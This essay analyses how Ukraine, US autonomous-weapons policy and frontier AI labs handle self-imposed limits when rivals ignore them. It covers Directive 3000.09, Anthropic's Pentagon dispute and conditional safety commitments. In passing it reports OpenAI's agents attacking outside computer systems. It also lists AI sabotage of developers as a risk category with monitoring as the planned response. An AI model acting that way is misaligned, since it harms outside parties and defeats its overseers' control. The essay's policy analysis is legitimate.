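Ukraine has not abandoned every rule that Russia ignores, and its treatment of prisoners is probably the clearest example. In March 2023 the UN human rights office reported on interviews with 203 Ukrainian prisoners of war and 229 Russian ones. More than 90% of the Ukrainians and about half of the Russians described torture or other ill-treatment. The office also documented the killing of 15 captured Ukrainians, and of 25 Russians who had been captured or were out of the fight. Ukraine also mistreated prisoners, then, but most of the abuse of Russians took place at capture, in early questioning or in transit, and it usually stopped when they reached an official camp. Ukrainians described abuse throughout their captivity in Russia. Ukraine, unlike Russia, let UN staff visit its camps.

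The two sides' conduct diverged further after that. Between late August 2024 and early February 2025, the UN office recorded the execution of 79 captured Ukrainians in 24 incidents. It documented Ukrainian forces killing one wounded Russian soldier in 2024. Ukraine has never claimed that Russia's crimes release it from its duties to prisoners. Its violations look mostly like failures to control soldiers at the front. Morrow found that this problem makes rules on prisoners harder to keep than rules on gas.

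Ukraine has come much closer to matching Russia's conduct on energy. Russia has attacked the Ukrainian power grid since October 2022, and Ukraine has struck Russian oil refineries in large numbers since early 2024. On 18 March 2025 Vladimir Putin told President Trump that Russia would stop attacking energy sites for 30 days, and Zelenskyy agreed the next day. The two governments signed no common text and had no neutral monitor. They also disagreed on the starting date, which Russia put at 18 March and Ukraine at 25 March. Each soon accused the other of dozens of violations. The truce lapsed in April, and both sides continued their strikes. In September 2025 Zelenskyy warned that if Russia blacked out Kyiv, Moscow would face blackouts too.

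Ukraine did not have to leave any treaty to strike Russian refineries. A refinery that supplies an army is generally a lawful target, so striking one is not a reprisal, and its legality does not depend on what Russia has done. An attack on a power station that mainly heats homes is much harder to justify, whoever carries it out.

| Rule or practice | Ukraine's choice | What it gains by matching Russia | Allies' attitude |
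| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humane treatment of prisoners | Keeps it as policy, with violations | Almost nothing | Expect compliance |
| No tear gas in battle | Keeps it, on the evidence so far | Little against troops with masks | Support its case against Russia |
| No anti-personnel mines | Declared a suspension and uses them | A modest gain against infantry | Divided |
| Sparing energy sites | Strikes them, but accepted a mutual halt | Less fuel and income for Russia | The US objected at first, then helped |

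Keeping every rule regardless of the enemy would explain Ukraine's policy on prisoners and gas, but not on mines. Matching Russia's conduct fits the energy strikes best, since Ukraine was willing to stop if Russia did. It fits the mine decision less well than Kostenko's words suggest. Kolb reads the suspension as an attempt to restore reciprocity, but Ukraine did not offer to resume the ban if Russia stopped laying mines. The suspension lasts until the threat to the country has passed, so it depends more on military need than on Russia's conduct.

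Judging each rule by what Ukraine would lose by keeping it explains all four choices, but partly because an analyst can decide how much each loss matters after seeing the decision. Mines are the real test of this explanation because, as earlier sections argued, the ban protects a defender's own people, which should have made Ukraine more reluctant to drop it. Zavorotko and Plotnikov answer that Russia will mine any ground it takes and keep no records. If that is right, a Ukrainian minefield that holds the line may leave fewer mines in the soil than a retreat would. The argument works only where anti-personnel mines decide whether the ground is lost, which the evidence suggests is uncommon. Ukraine has not published an estimate of how often it happens.

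Allies probably had a large influence on which rules Ukraine kept. The United States supplied anti-personnel mines eight months before the suspension, so Ukraine had little reason to fear that its most powerful supporter would object. Several European governments did object, but they did not threaten to cut military aid. Using gas or abusing prisoners as a policy would have been far more likely to make allies withhold weapons and money. Abusing prisoners could also have endangered the exchanges that have brought thousands of Ukrainians home. American officials discouraged strikes on Russian refineries in 2024 because they feared higher oil prices. By October 2025, the *Financial Times* was reporting that American intelligence was helping Ukraine carry out such strikes. This suggests that allies enforce a limit when it suits their own interests, which are not always humanitarian.

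### Treaties that nobody can leave in wartime

Kolb worries that Ukraine's example will discourage other governments from joining treaties that they can't leave during a war. The three new members of the mine ban are weak evidence against this, because none of them had much use for mines. The states that matter most are those with a land border to defend against a dangerous neighbour, and five of them have just left the ban.

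The treaty's bar on withdrawing during a war has kept Ukraine legally bound, but it also encouraged Poland and Finland to leave while they were at peace. A treaty could allow a narrower exit, for example by letting a member suspend the ban on its own territory once a neutral body had confirmed that an invader was using the weapon there. The member would have to record every mine and return to the ban when the war ended. Some of the five states that left might have stayed under such a clause. But it would also have let Ukraine, the most heavily mined country in the world, lawfully lay more mines, and the treaty's drafters had rejected that trade-off.

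## Human control of weapons when rivals do not require it

No treaty requires a person to control what an autonomous weapon attacks. States that insist on human control mostly do so under their own policies, which they can change during a war without notice. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the best-known of these, the American policy, complaining that competitors use autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight".

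### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012. The current public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Its central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

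The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that a human has to assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate by itself. A person does not have to approve each strike. Pentagon officials don't always describe the rule this way. One claimed that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That is wrong if it means that somebody must choose every target.

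The directive is more specific about engineering:

- **Testing.** The weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures.
- **Time and area.** It must finish its attack within the period and place that the commander intended. Otherwise it must stop or ask the operator for more input.
- **Controls.** Trained operators must be able to see the weapon's status and have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.
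- **Senior review.** Three top officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before any unit receives them.

Some weapons do not need the senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, and supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not apply to mines, even though they also attack without an operator choosing the victim.

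The directive therefore does not ban any weapon outright. It is closer to the technical standards the United States has set for self-destructing mines than to the Mine Ban Treaty.

### The case for speed

Trump's order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which he signed on 5 June. It gave Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and requires annual reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no revised directive appears to be public. Hegseth must tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days, so they may have seen an unpublished revision.

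Commentators disagree about whether the memorandum makes policy more or less cautious. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) speculates that the rewrite may relax the human-judgment standard for non-lethal or lower-risk systems. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, thinks the administration has become more careful, because the memorandum demands rigorous testing. The text supports both readings. Trump told agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers" to deployment, and also to make sure that operators can monitor and correct AI systems. Some of the control he wants is over suppliers, who must not be able to disable or alter a military AI system without the government's approval.

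Hegseth makes the fullest argument for speed in the AI strategy he issued in January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). He describes military AI as a race in which the side that learns faster wins, and concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He doesn't define imperfect alignment, but the phrase probably covers AI systems that don't reliably do what their users intend. He wants the newest commercial models in military use within 30 days of their public release. He lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, and a new board can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. The board could presumably waive parts of Directive 3000.09, which is not a statute.

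Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) goes further, claiming that the strategy "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgment. Nothing in the strategy's text removes the requirement, though Hegseth ordered officials to align existing AI policy with the strategy.

Hegseth has a point that delay can kill soldiers too. An army that spends two years perfecting a drone interceptor loses people to drones in the meantime. But he doesn't estimate how long testing takes, or how much of the delay comes from slow purchasing. He also treats testing mainly as an obstacle, although an untested weapon may not give the army any advantage. The pressure for speed has continued. Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent,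 2026) reports that it should begin operating by October 2027.

### Limits that protect the army itself

Senator Ruben Gallego answered the June memorandum a week later in a letter to Hegseth. He argues mostly from American interests. Gallego (2026) warns that hastily fielded weapons could fire on American or allied troops, and that an enemy might trick them into doing so. An ally that lost soldiers or civilians this way might close its bases or airspace to American forces. Gallego asked for answers by 26 June. About a week after writing the letter, he told NOTUS that he had heard nothing.

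An accident like the first of these happened on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, when an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. The software had classified the plane as an anti-radar missile, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Ten days later another Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

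The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later examined the Patriot's performance. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the war, while Patriot units faced nine ballistic missile attacks. If the software had misclassified one in every 1,000 friendly flights as a missile, it would have raised about 41 false alarms and nine real ones. Tests with mostly hostile targets would not reveal this problem. The board also found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, so having a person who could refuse to fire was not much of a safeguard.

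Testing for such conditions meets the earlier criterion that a limit should benefit its user. If China fields an air-defence system that shoots down Chinese aircraft, the United States gains nothing by fielding one that shoots down American aircraft. A rival's carelessness is therefore no reason to drop realistic testing. An army under attack might sensibly accept a shorter test for a weapon it needs at once, and the directive's waiver already allows for that.

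Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official whose job was to update the directive in 2022, told NOTUS that he is less worried than others about the coming revision because he trusts the military to prioritize reliable weapons. Armies have strong reasons to want weapons that work, but the Army fielded the Patriot with these flaws, and the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its operational testing office by two-thirds, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

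Other limits do more for civilians and are harder to justify by self-interest:

| Limit | Whom it mainly protects | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Realistic testing | The user's troops, allies and civilians | Later fielding |
| A way to stop the weapon | The user's troops, allies and civilians | Little, unless jamming cuts the link |
| Limits on time and area | The user's troops and civilians | Some missed targets |
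| Human approval of each target | Civilians and surrendering soldiers | Time in every attack, and a working link |
| No autonomous attacks on people | Civilians and enemy soldiers | A whole class of targets |

The directive requires some form of the first three but neither of the last two. An opponent that skips human approval may be able to shoot first, so here a government does face the choice Kostenko described.

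How much human approval protects civilians depends on what the approver can check. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that approval may not ensure real control when AI shortens the time available to intervene. NOTUS reports that Anthropic's AI model Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds, though many officers were presumably working at once. An officer who sees only a target's label also can't catch an error in that label. In the first days of the war, American forces hit a girls' school that their records labelled as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date.

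An approval rule could therefore slow an army down and still protect few civilians if the people approving strikes lack time or information. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the directive should treat the software that finds and selects targets as part of the weapon. That seems right, since the error in the school strike apparently happened before anyone fired.

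### What jamming does to human control in Ukraine

The war between Russia and Ukraine provides the best evidence of the military disadvantages of human control. Pilots on both sides steer most small attack drones by radio, using live video. Jammers can cut that link, often in the last few hundred metres, when the drone is low and close to the enemy. If the drone needs its pilot until impact, it then misses.

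One way to stop jammers from cutting a pilot's link to a drone is to run the link through a thin optical fibre that unrolls behind the drone. The pilot keeps full control, but the spool adds weight and limits the drone's range. Russia began using such drones widely in 2024, and Ukraine soon followed.

The other solution is to give the drone some autonomy. With terminal guidance, the pilot picks a target on the screen, and the software follows it and completes the attack if the link fails. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that this raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At those rates, an army needs five to ten drones per hit without the software and fewer than two with it. The estimate may be too high, because developers have an interest in reporting good results and performance varies with the weather and the target.

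That is a large advantage, but an army can have it while a person still chooses every target. Directive 3000.09 would class such a drone as semi-autonomous. The pilot loses the chance to call off the attack after the link breaks, for instance if a soldier surrenders or a civilian walks into view. This is a fairly small loss when the drone has only a few seconds left to fly, comparable to firing a guided missile that nobody can recall.

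Ukrainian commanders and manufacturers generally say that a human selects or approves the target. In 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Ukrainian units had used software from the company Swarmer to coordinate groups of drones in more than 100 operations. After a person authorized the attack, the drones' software determined which would strike and when. Ukraine's security service said that during its June 2025 raid on Russian bomber bases, software could take over if pilots lost contact with their drones.

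Ukraine's military intelligence said in 2025 that a Russian drone called the V2U could search for and choose targets without an operator. Investigators found a small AI computer in the wreckage. This shows that the drone could run such software, but not whether Russian units let it attack without approval.

Jamming pushes both armies to reduce the human role, whereas in the usual pattern one side breaks a rule and the other responds. Ukraine would want terminal guidance even if a pilot controlled every Russian drone, because it has to overcome Russian jamming. Ukraine giving up human approval would not lead Russia to restore it. Ukraine's decision therefore depends almost entirely on direct military value.

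That value is probably modest for short flights at the front, where terminal guidance and fibre-optic links already defeat much of the jamming. It is larger beyond radio range, where no pilot can see the target, and against mass drone attacks that arrive faster than operators can respond. Defence against drones is morally easier, because an interceptor that picks its own targets endangers few people if it can tell drones from crewed aircraft. Human approval protects civilians most when a drone hunts for soldiers behind the front, where it may encounter farmers, refugees and people trying to surrender.

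### Anthropic's refusal

A supplier can also limit what an army does with its product. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security work but still banned using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion. Hegseth's January strategy then required every AI contract to allow "any lawful use".

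On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. Amodei refused, saying that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence but that today's AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". On 27 February Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that using Claude in Pentagon systems was a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the department exclude a product on security grounds. Three days later the Pentagon ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

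Amodei refuses to power autonomous weapons because the models are not reliable enough. Reliability matters to the army as much as to anyone, and his objection would no longer apply if the models became good enough. He also refuses to support surveillance of Americans, on the grounds of their rights, and a foreign rival's conduct doesn't affect that objection. China's surveillance of its own citizens, for example, gives the United States no military reason to watch Americans.

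The Pentagon's strongest argument was that officers need to know a tool will work when they use it, and that a private company is not accountable to voters for military decisions. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing national security functions (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In August, a judge in California had held that the Pentagon acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism. Both rulings can stand because the Pentagon had made two designations under different laws, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

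The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work. Anthropic said it was considering further review. A worry about dependence could justify buying from another supplier, but it is a weaker justification for Trump's order to every civilian agency.

Rival suppliers limited what the refusal could achieve. xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified systems, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Trump's order. OpenAI's contract allows its models to be used for all lawful purposes, but bars them from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI said this refers to the rules in force at signing, so a later, looser directive would not weaken the condition. But the Pentagon's 2023 directive doesn't require a person to approve each target, so OpenAI's condition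 rules out much less than Anthropic's did.

The immediate effect on weapons was probably small. In April 2026 the Congressional Research Service knew of no public evidence that the Pentagon was using Claude, or any similar model, inside an autonomous weapon.

The refusal may have mattered more in Congress. Liang connects the Senate's new interest in military AI to unease about the administration's policies, including its treatment of Anthropic. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would put the directive's standard of human judgment and its review process into statute. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon would have to track near misses and record how the weapons selected targets. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. A law would also bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it used.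 It is hard to know how much of this would have happened without the dispute, because Trump's order to rewrite the directive also alarmed some of the same senators.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose protocol on mines binds Russia, Ukraine and the United States. The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

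Since 2024 a group of government experts has had the task of drafting elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether the agreement would be legally binding. The text the group agreed in September 2026 was therefore material for negotiation and placed no duties on anyone. Earlier drafts would have banned weapons that cannot comply with the law of war and required "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over the rest, partly by limiting their targets, duration and area of operation. Much of that resembles Directive 3000.09.

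The convention's review conference met in November to decide what to do next. On the first day, Russia held up proceedings in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). By the middle of the conference, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The members still could not agree on a mandate to negotiate one, and the conference ended with what Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, describes as a minimal consensus. The United States, another major military power, also resists a treaty. In November 2025 it joined Russia in voting against a UN resolution on autonomous weapons.

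Supporters of a rule requiring human control could negotiate a treaty outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions when that convention failed to ban them. The treaty would probably be stronger but lack the states most likely to use the weapons. Its members would be in the position Ukraine was in in 2022, bound by a rule that a likely enemy had never accepted. They should decide before they sign whether the rule allows any exception in that situation.

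### Could rivals check each other?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Center for a New American Security, 2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth examine why past limits on weapons held or failed. They argue that success depends first on whether states want the limit, given the weapon's military value and how horrible people think it is, and then on whether the limit is workable. States need a clear line between what is allowed and what isn't, and some way to see whether others are complying. An agreement is easier when only a few countries have to join. Whether it is legally binding seems to matter less.

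A rule that a person must approve every target does badly on most of these counts. The military disadvantage of following it may grow as machines get faster. States have argued for years over what counts as an autonomous weapon, and many of them can build one from commercial parts. Verification is probably the worst problem. A drone that waits for approval can look identical to one that doesn't, as the V2U wreckage shows, and an army could remove the approval step with a software update after inspectors left.

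That makes reciprocity hard to rely on. By the earlier calculation about secret cheating, if inspectors have a 10% chance of noticing that an army has removed human approval, a threat to abandon the limit works only if both sides expect at least ten more rounds. If the chance is 1%, they must expect at least a hundred, and enemies at war can't count on that many.

A government that requires human approval only when a rival does would usually be guessing about the rival's conduct. In his memorandum, for example, Trump accuses competitors of disregarding human oversight but names no country or weapon. If the United States loosened its rules on that basis, rivals could cite the change to justify loosening theirs, and neither side would know whether the other had ever required human approval.

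Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states might do better to limit features they can observe, such as a weapon's size or range, or to accept intrusive inspections. An agreement limiting small autonomous drones to light warheads would be easier to check than one about their software, though it would do little to protect a person attacked by one of these drones.

States may also agree on limits that each would want to keep anyway. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government can inspect the other's command software, but each has good reason to keep a person in charge whatever the other does, because a false alarm from its own computers could start a war that destroys it.

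## AI companies' safety commitments when competitors do not match them

An AI company's voluntary safety limits have even less legal backing than an army's policy on autonomous weapons. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, largely because it did not expect its rivals to pause too.

### The promise Anthropic withdrew

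Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original promise as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

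Anthropic's promise to pause was never completely unconditional. The company could always rewrite the policy, and earlier versions warned that it might lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. Still, the default was to pause, and Anthropic would have had to justify doing anything else.

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and reversed that default. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that the public cares about the total risk from all developers. If one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this had not happened yet. Semafor reports that an executive told *TIME* it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

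The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for every frontier developer.

| What the AI could do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all developers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its current filters, access controls and security | Make a strong argument that use or theft of the model won't make small groups much more dangerous |
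| Replace the rare experts needed to design new ones | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers | Make the same argument for well-funded teams |
| Sabotage its developer or another important institution | Report on the models' capabilities and behaviour, its monitoring and the overall risk | Make a strong argument that the AI won't carry out sabotage that makes a catastrophe much likelier |
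| Automate AI research or speed it up dramatically | Pursue ambitious security projects, log and monitor critical work, test alignment, get outside review | Make a strong argument that neither a top-tier state nor a malicious insider could use the model to cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard for known weapons and for sabotage anyway, though it does not guarantee this. Its plan differs most from the recommendation on automated research, where the recommendation specifies a result and the plan lists activities. A company could complete every project on that list and still be unable to show that its model is safe from theft by a foreign intelligence service.

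Anthropic also committed to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead partly by arguing that rivals already impose similar risks, it must explain how its safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to press for regulation. If that argument is a major part of its justification, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, must also approve the report. These rules make the company's reasoning more visible but don't stop it from releasing a model.

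### Three commitments that depend on rivals

Appendix A of the policy contains the commitments that depend on what competitors do. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research.

1. Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment until it can. The duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
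2. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It must then match or exceed those competitors' overall level of protection, and delay until it does.
3. Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. It must make a significant effort to catch up, but it need not delay anything.

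None of these commitments requires a delay in a close race against a careless rival. The first doesn't apply because Anthropic has no clear lead, and the second because one competitor can't show that its model is safe. Anthropic has left itself to decide what to do when an opponent openly ignores the rule. In its policy, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to do so. Any company is free to pause, so this gives outsiders little more to rely on.

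The second commitment is also fragile, because one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from it. The old reservations to the Geneva Protocol similarly released states when one member of an enemy alliance used gas.

The first commitment requires "clear evidence", so it doesn't apply if Anthropic thinks it is probably ahead but isn't sure. Uncertainty about rivals therefore tends to reduce Anthropic's duties. According to the policy, Anthropic will often lack the information to know which scenario it is in.

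### The threshold Anthropic met in November

Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, appears to be the latest. On 10 November Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) still treated version 3.4 as current two days later and reported finding no separate announcement of the decision on Anthropic's website.

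The threshold is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met by an observed or expected doubling in the pace of AI progress, if the doubling plausibly comes largely from automated research and seems likely to lead to further acceleration. A doubled pace means two years' progress in one. If the effective scale of AI training normally grew ninefold in a year, it would grow about 81-fold at the doubled pace.

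Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The technical report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, says the model itself probably hasn't crossed it.

This does not seem to trigger the delaying commitments. The first applies to a highly capable model that Anthropic has or "will imminently develop". The expected models might count, but the filing doesn't say when they will arrive. Anthropic would also need clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the opposite. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI has started to help build its successors across the industry. The second commitment requires strong evidence that all competitors with such a model have contained the risk, which would be hard to claim after OpenAI's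 agents attacked outside computer systems in the summer of 2026. The third commitment never depended on the threshold.

Meeting the threshold also triggers Anthropic's plan to carry out the projects in the last row of the table, and requires it to get a full external review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a highly capable model. The company told investors that it was still evaluating the implications.

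### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind treat rivals

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its safety requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must then announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, so this clause may change or already have changed.

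The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework presents its protective measures as recommendations for the whole industry. It says the company's adoption of these measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. It doesn't specify which competitors count or what evidence Google DeepMind would need.

| Developer | Default | Effect of a careless rival |
| --- | --- | --- |
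| Anthropic | Its own plans, with extra duties in some scenarios | Can prevent the extra duties from applying |
| OpenAI (2025 text) | Its stated safeguards | Can permit weaker ones, on conditions |
| Google DeepMind (2025 text) | Its stated safeguards, as recommendations | May affect whether it adopts them |

OpenAI's clause is the closest of the three to the law of reprisals, because the company has to check the facts, make its decision public and limit its response. The clause has no equivalent of the rule that a reprisal must end when the enemy complies. It is better suited to dealing with a careless rival than Anthropic's appendix is, because outsiders can see from it what OpenAI would have to show before lowering its safeguards.

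### Why a lone pause might make things worse

In June 2026, Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would change who leads the field without giving society a real chance to deliberate (Quartz, 2026). It said a credible slowdown would require several leading companies in more than one country to stop on the same terms and be able to verify each other's compliance.

The paused company would probably also lose customers, researchers and money, and with them some of its ability to study dangerous models or persuade governments. Amodei believes that a careful company can raise the industry's standards by competing on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become more interested in the practice. He thinks this works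 best for the company in the lead.

The last argument is about China. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American companies and policymakers fear a unilateral slowdown would let Chinese developers take the lead. Amodei calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first. However, he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

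The writer Scott Alexander has defended a similar position against people who want employees of the leading companies to stop work and raise the alarm. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies most concerned about safety. If both fail, he wants to keep open a third plan, in which the careful companies build as large a lead as possible and use it to make their models safer before release.

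### Why a conditional promise might be worth little

Anthropic's conditions depend on whether it is ahead, whether its rivals are careful and whether its models have crossed the threshold. The company judges all three itself, and it has a large financial interest in the answers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's prospectus to mean that its business will lose to rivals unless it uses AI to speed up AI research. A company that believes this has a reason to decide that its lead is too small to trigger a delay.

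Outsiders can check only part of the evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read an unredacted version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. According to Zinner, METR calculated that the report's figures implied a 1.97-fold acceleration, just short of the twofold threshold. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations thought it probably had not. The published version left out too much for ordinary readers to decide the question themselves. Anthropic said it removed information that might help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean the public has to trust the company on a close call.

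Withdrawing a promise also affects how people treat the next one. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Some of them presumably chose to work for Anthropic because of those promises. As with the reviewed limits discussed earlier, a rival that expects Anthropic to drop its restraint under pressure has less reason to match it. Anthropic has published five versions of the policy since February. Most of the later changes were small, but one redefined the research threshold four months before the company met it.

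On 18 November 2026, a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. The statement says Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cite Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral commitment to pause. They had counted over 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

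The number of signatures doesn't show that Anthropic is more dangerous than its competitors, most of which never promised as much. Companies may learn not to make strong promises, just as Kolb worries that Ukraine's experience will discourage governments from joining treaties they can't leave in wartime. But if nobody criticized a company for dropping a promise, promises would be worth even less.

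Other critics reject the conditions altogether. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik (2026) objects that Alexander's third plan is in practice the same as an openly nationalist race, because both assume that "we" are the good side and should therefore go faster, an assumption any developer can make. Alexander also wants a global pause, however, which narrows the disagreement, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, accepts that the practical differences are smaller than they first appear.

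Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests a compromise in which one company stops its most advanced training, announces the pause, and moves the affected staff to safety research and products. If this doesn't lead others to pause, the company resumes. It can define the pause to suit its own teams, without first negotiating a definition with competitors. Irving also disputes that companies would find it easier to promise a pause on condition that others join. Such a promise requires them to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals will do, and companies rarely act on such evidence.

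Irving's plan for a temporary pause limits the damage if nobody follows, which addresses much of Anthropic's worry about pausing alone. But rivals who expect the company to resume soon can wait instead of pausing too. The plan would work best if the company said in advance how long it would pause and what would count as others following.

Anthropic's reasoning supports adding an escape clause to its promise to pause better than it supports removing the promise. Anthropic said it feared a future in which careless rivals had pulled ahead, but it could have kept the promise until there was public evidence that this had happened. It also objected that lists of safeguards written years in advance were too rigid, but it could have loosened the lists without giving up the pause.

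### A calculation with a careless rival

Suppose a lab's model carries a 2% risk of catastrophe if released with safeguards and 6% without them. A careless rival will release a similar model at 6% risk whatever the lab does. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − r), where a is the lab's risk and r is the rival's.

| The lab's choice | Lab's risk | Rival's risk | Total risk |
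| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Releases with safeguards | 2% | 6% | 7.9% |
| Releases without safeguards | 6% | 6% | 11.6% |
| Does not release | 0% | 6% | 6.0% |

Dropping the safeguards adds 3.8 percentage points to the total risk, almost as much as the 4 points it would add if there were no rival, so the rival's carelessness is not by itself a reason to drop them.

The argument for dropping them has to be that keeping them makes the rival more dangerous, for instance because the lab falls behind and can no longer influence anyone. Dropping the safeguards is safer only if

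1 − 0.98(1 − r) > 0.116, which gives r > 9.8%.

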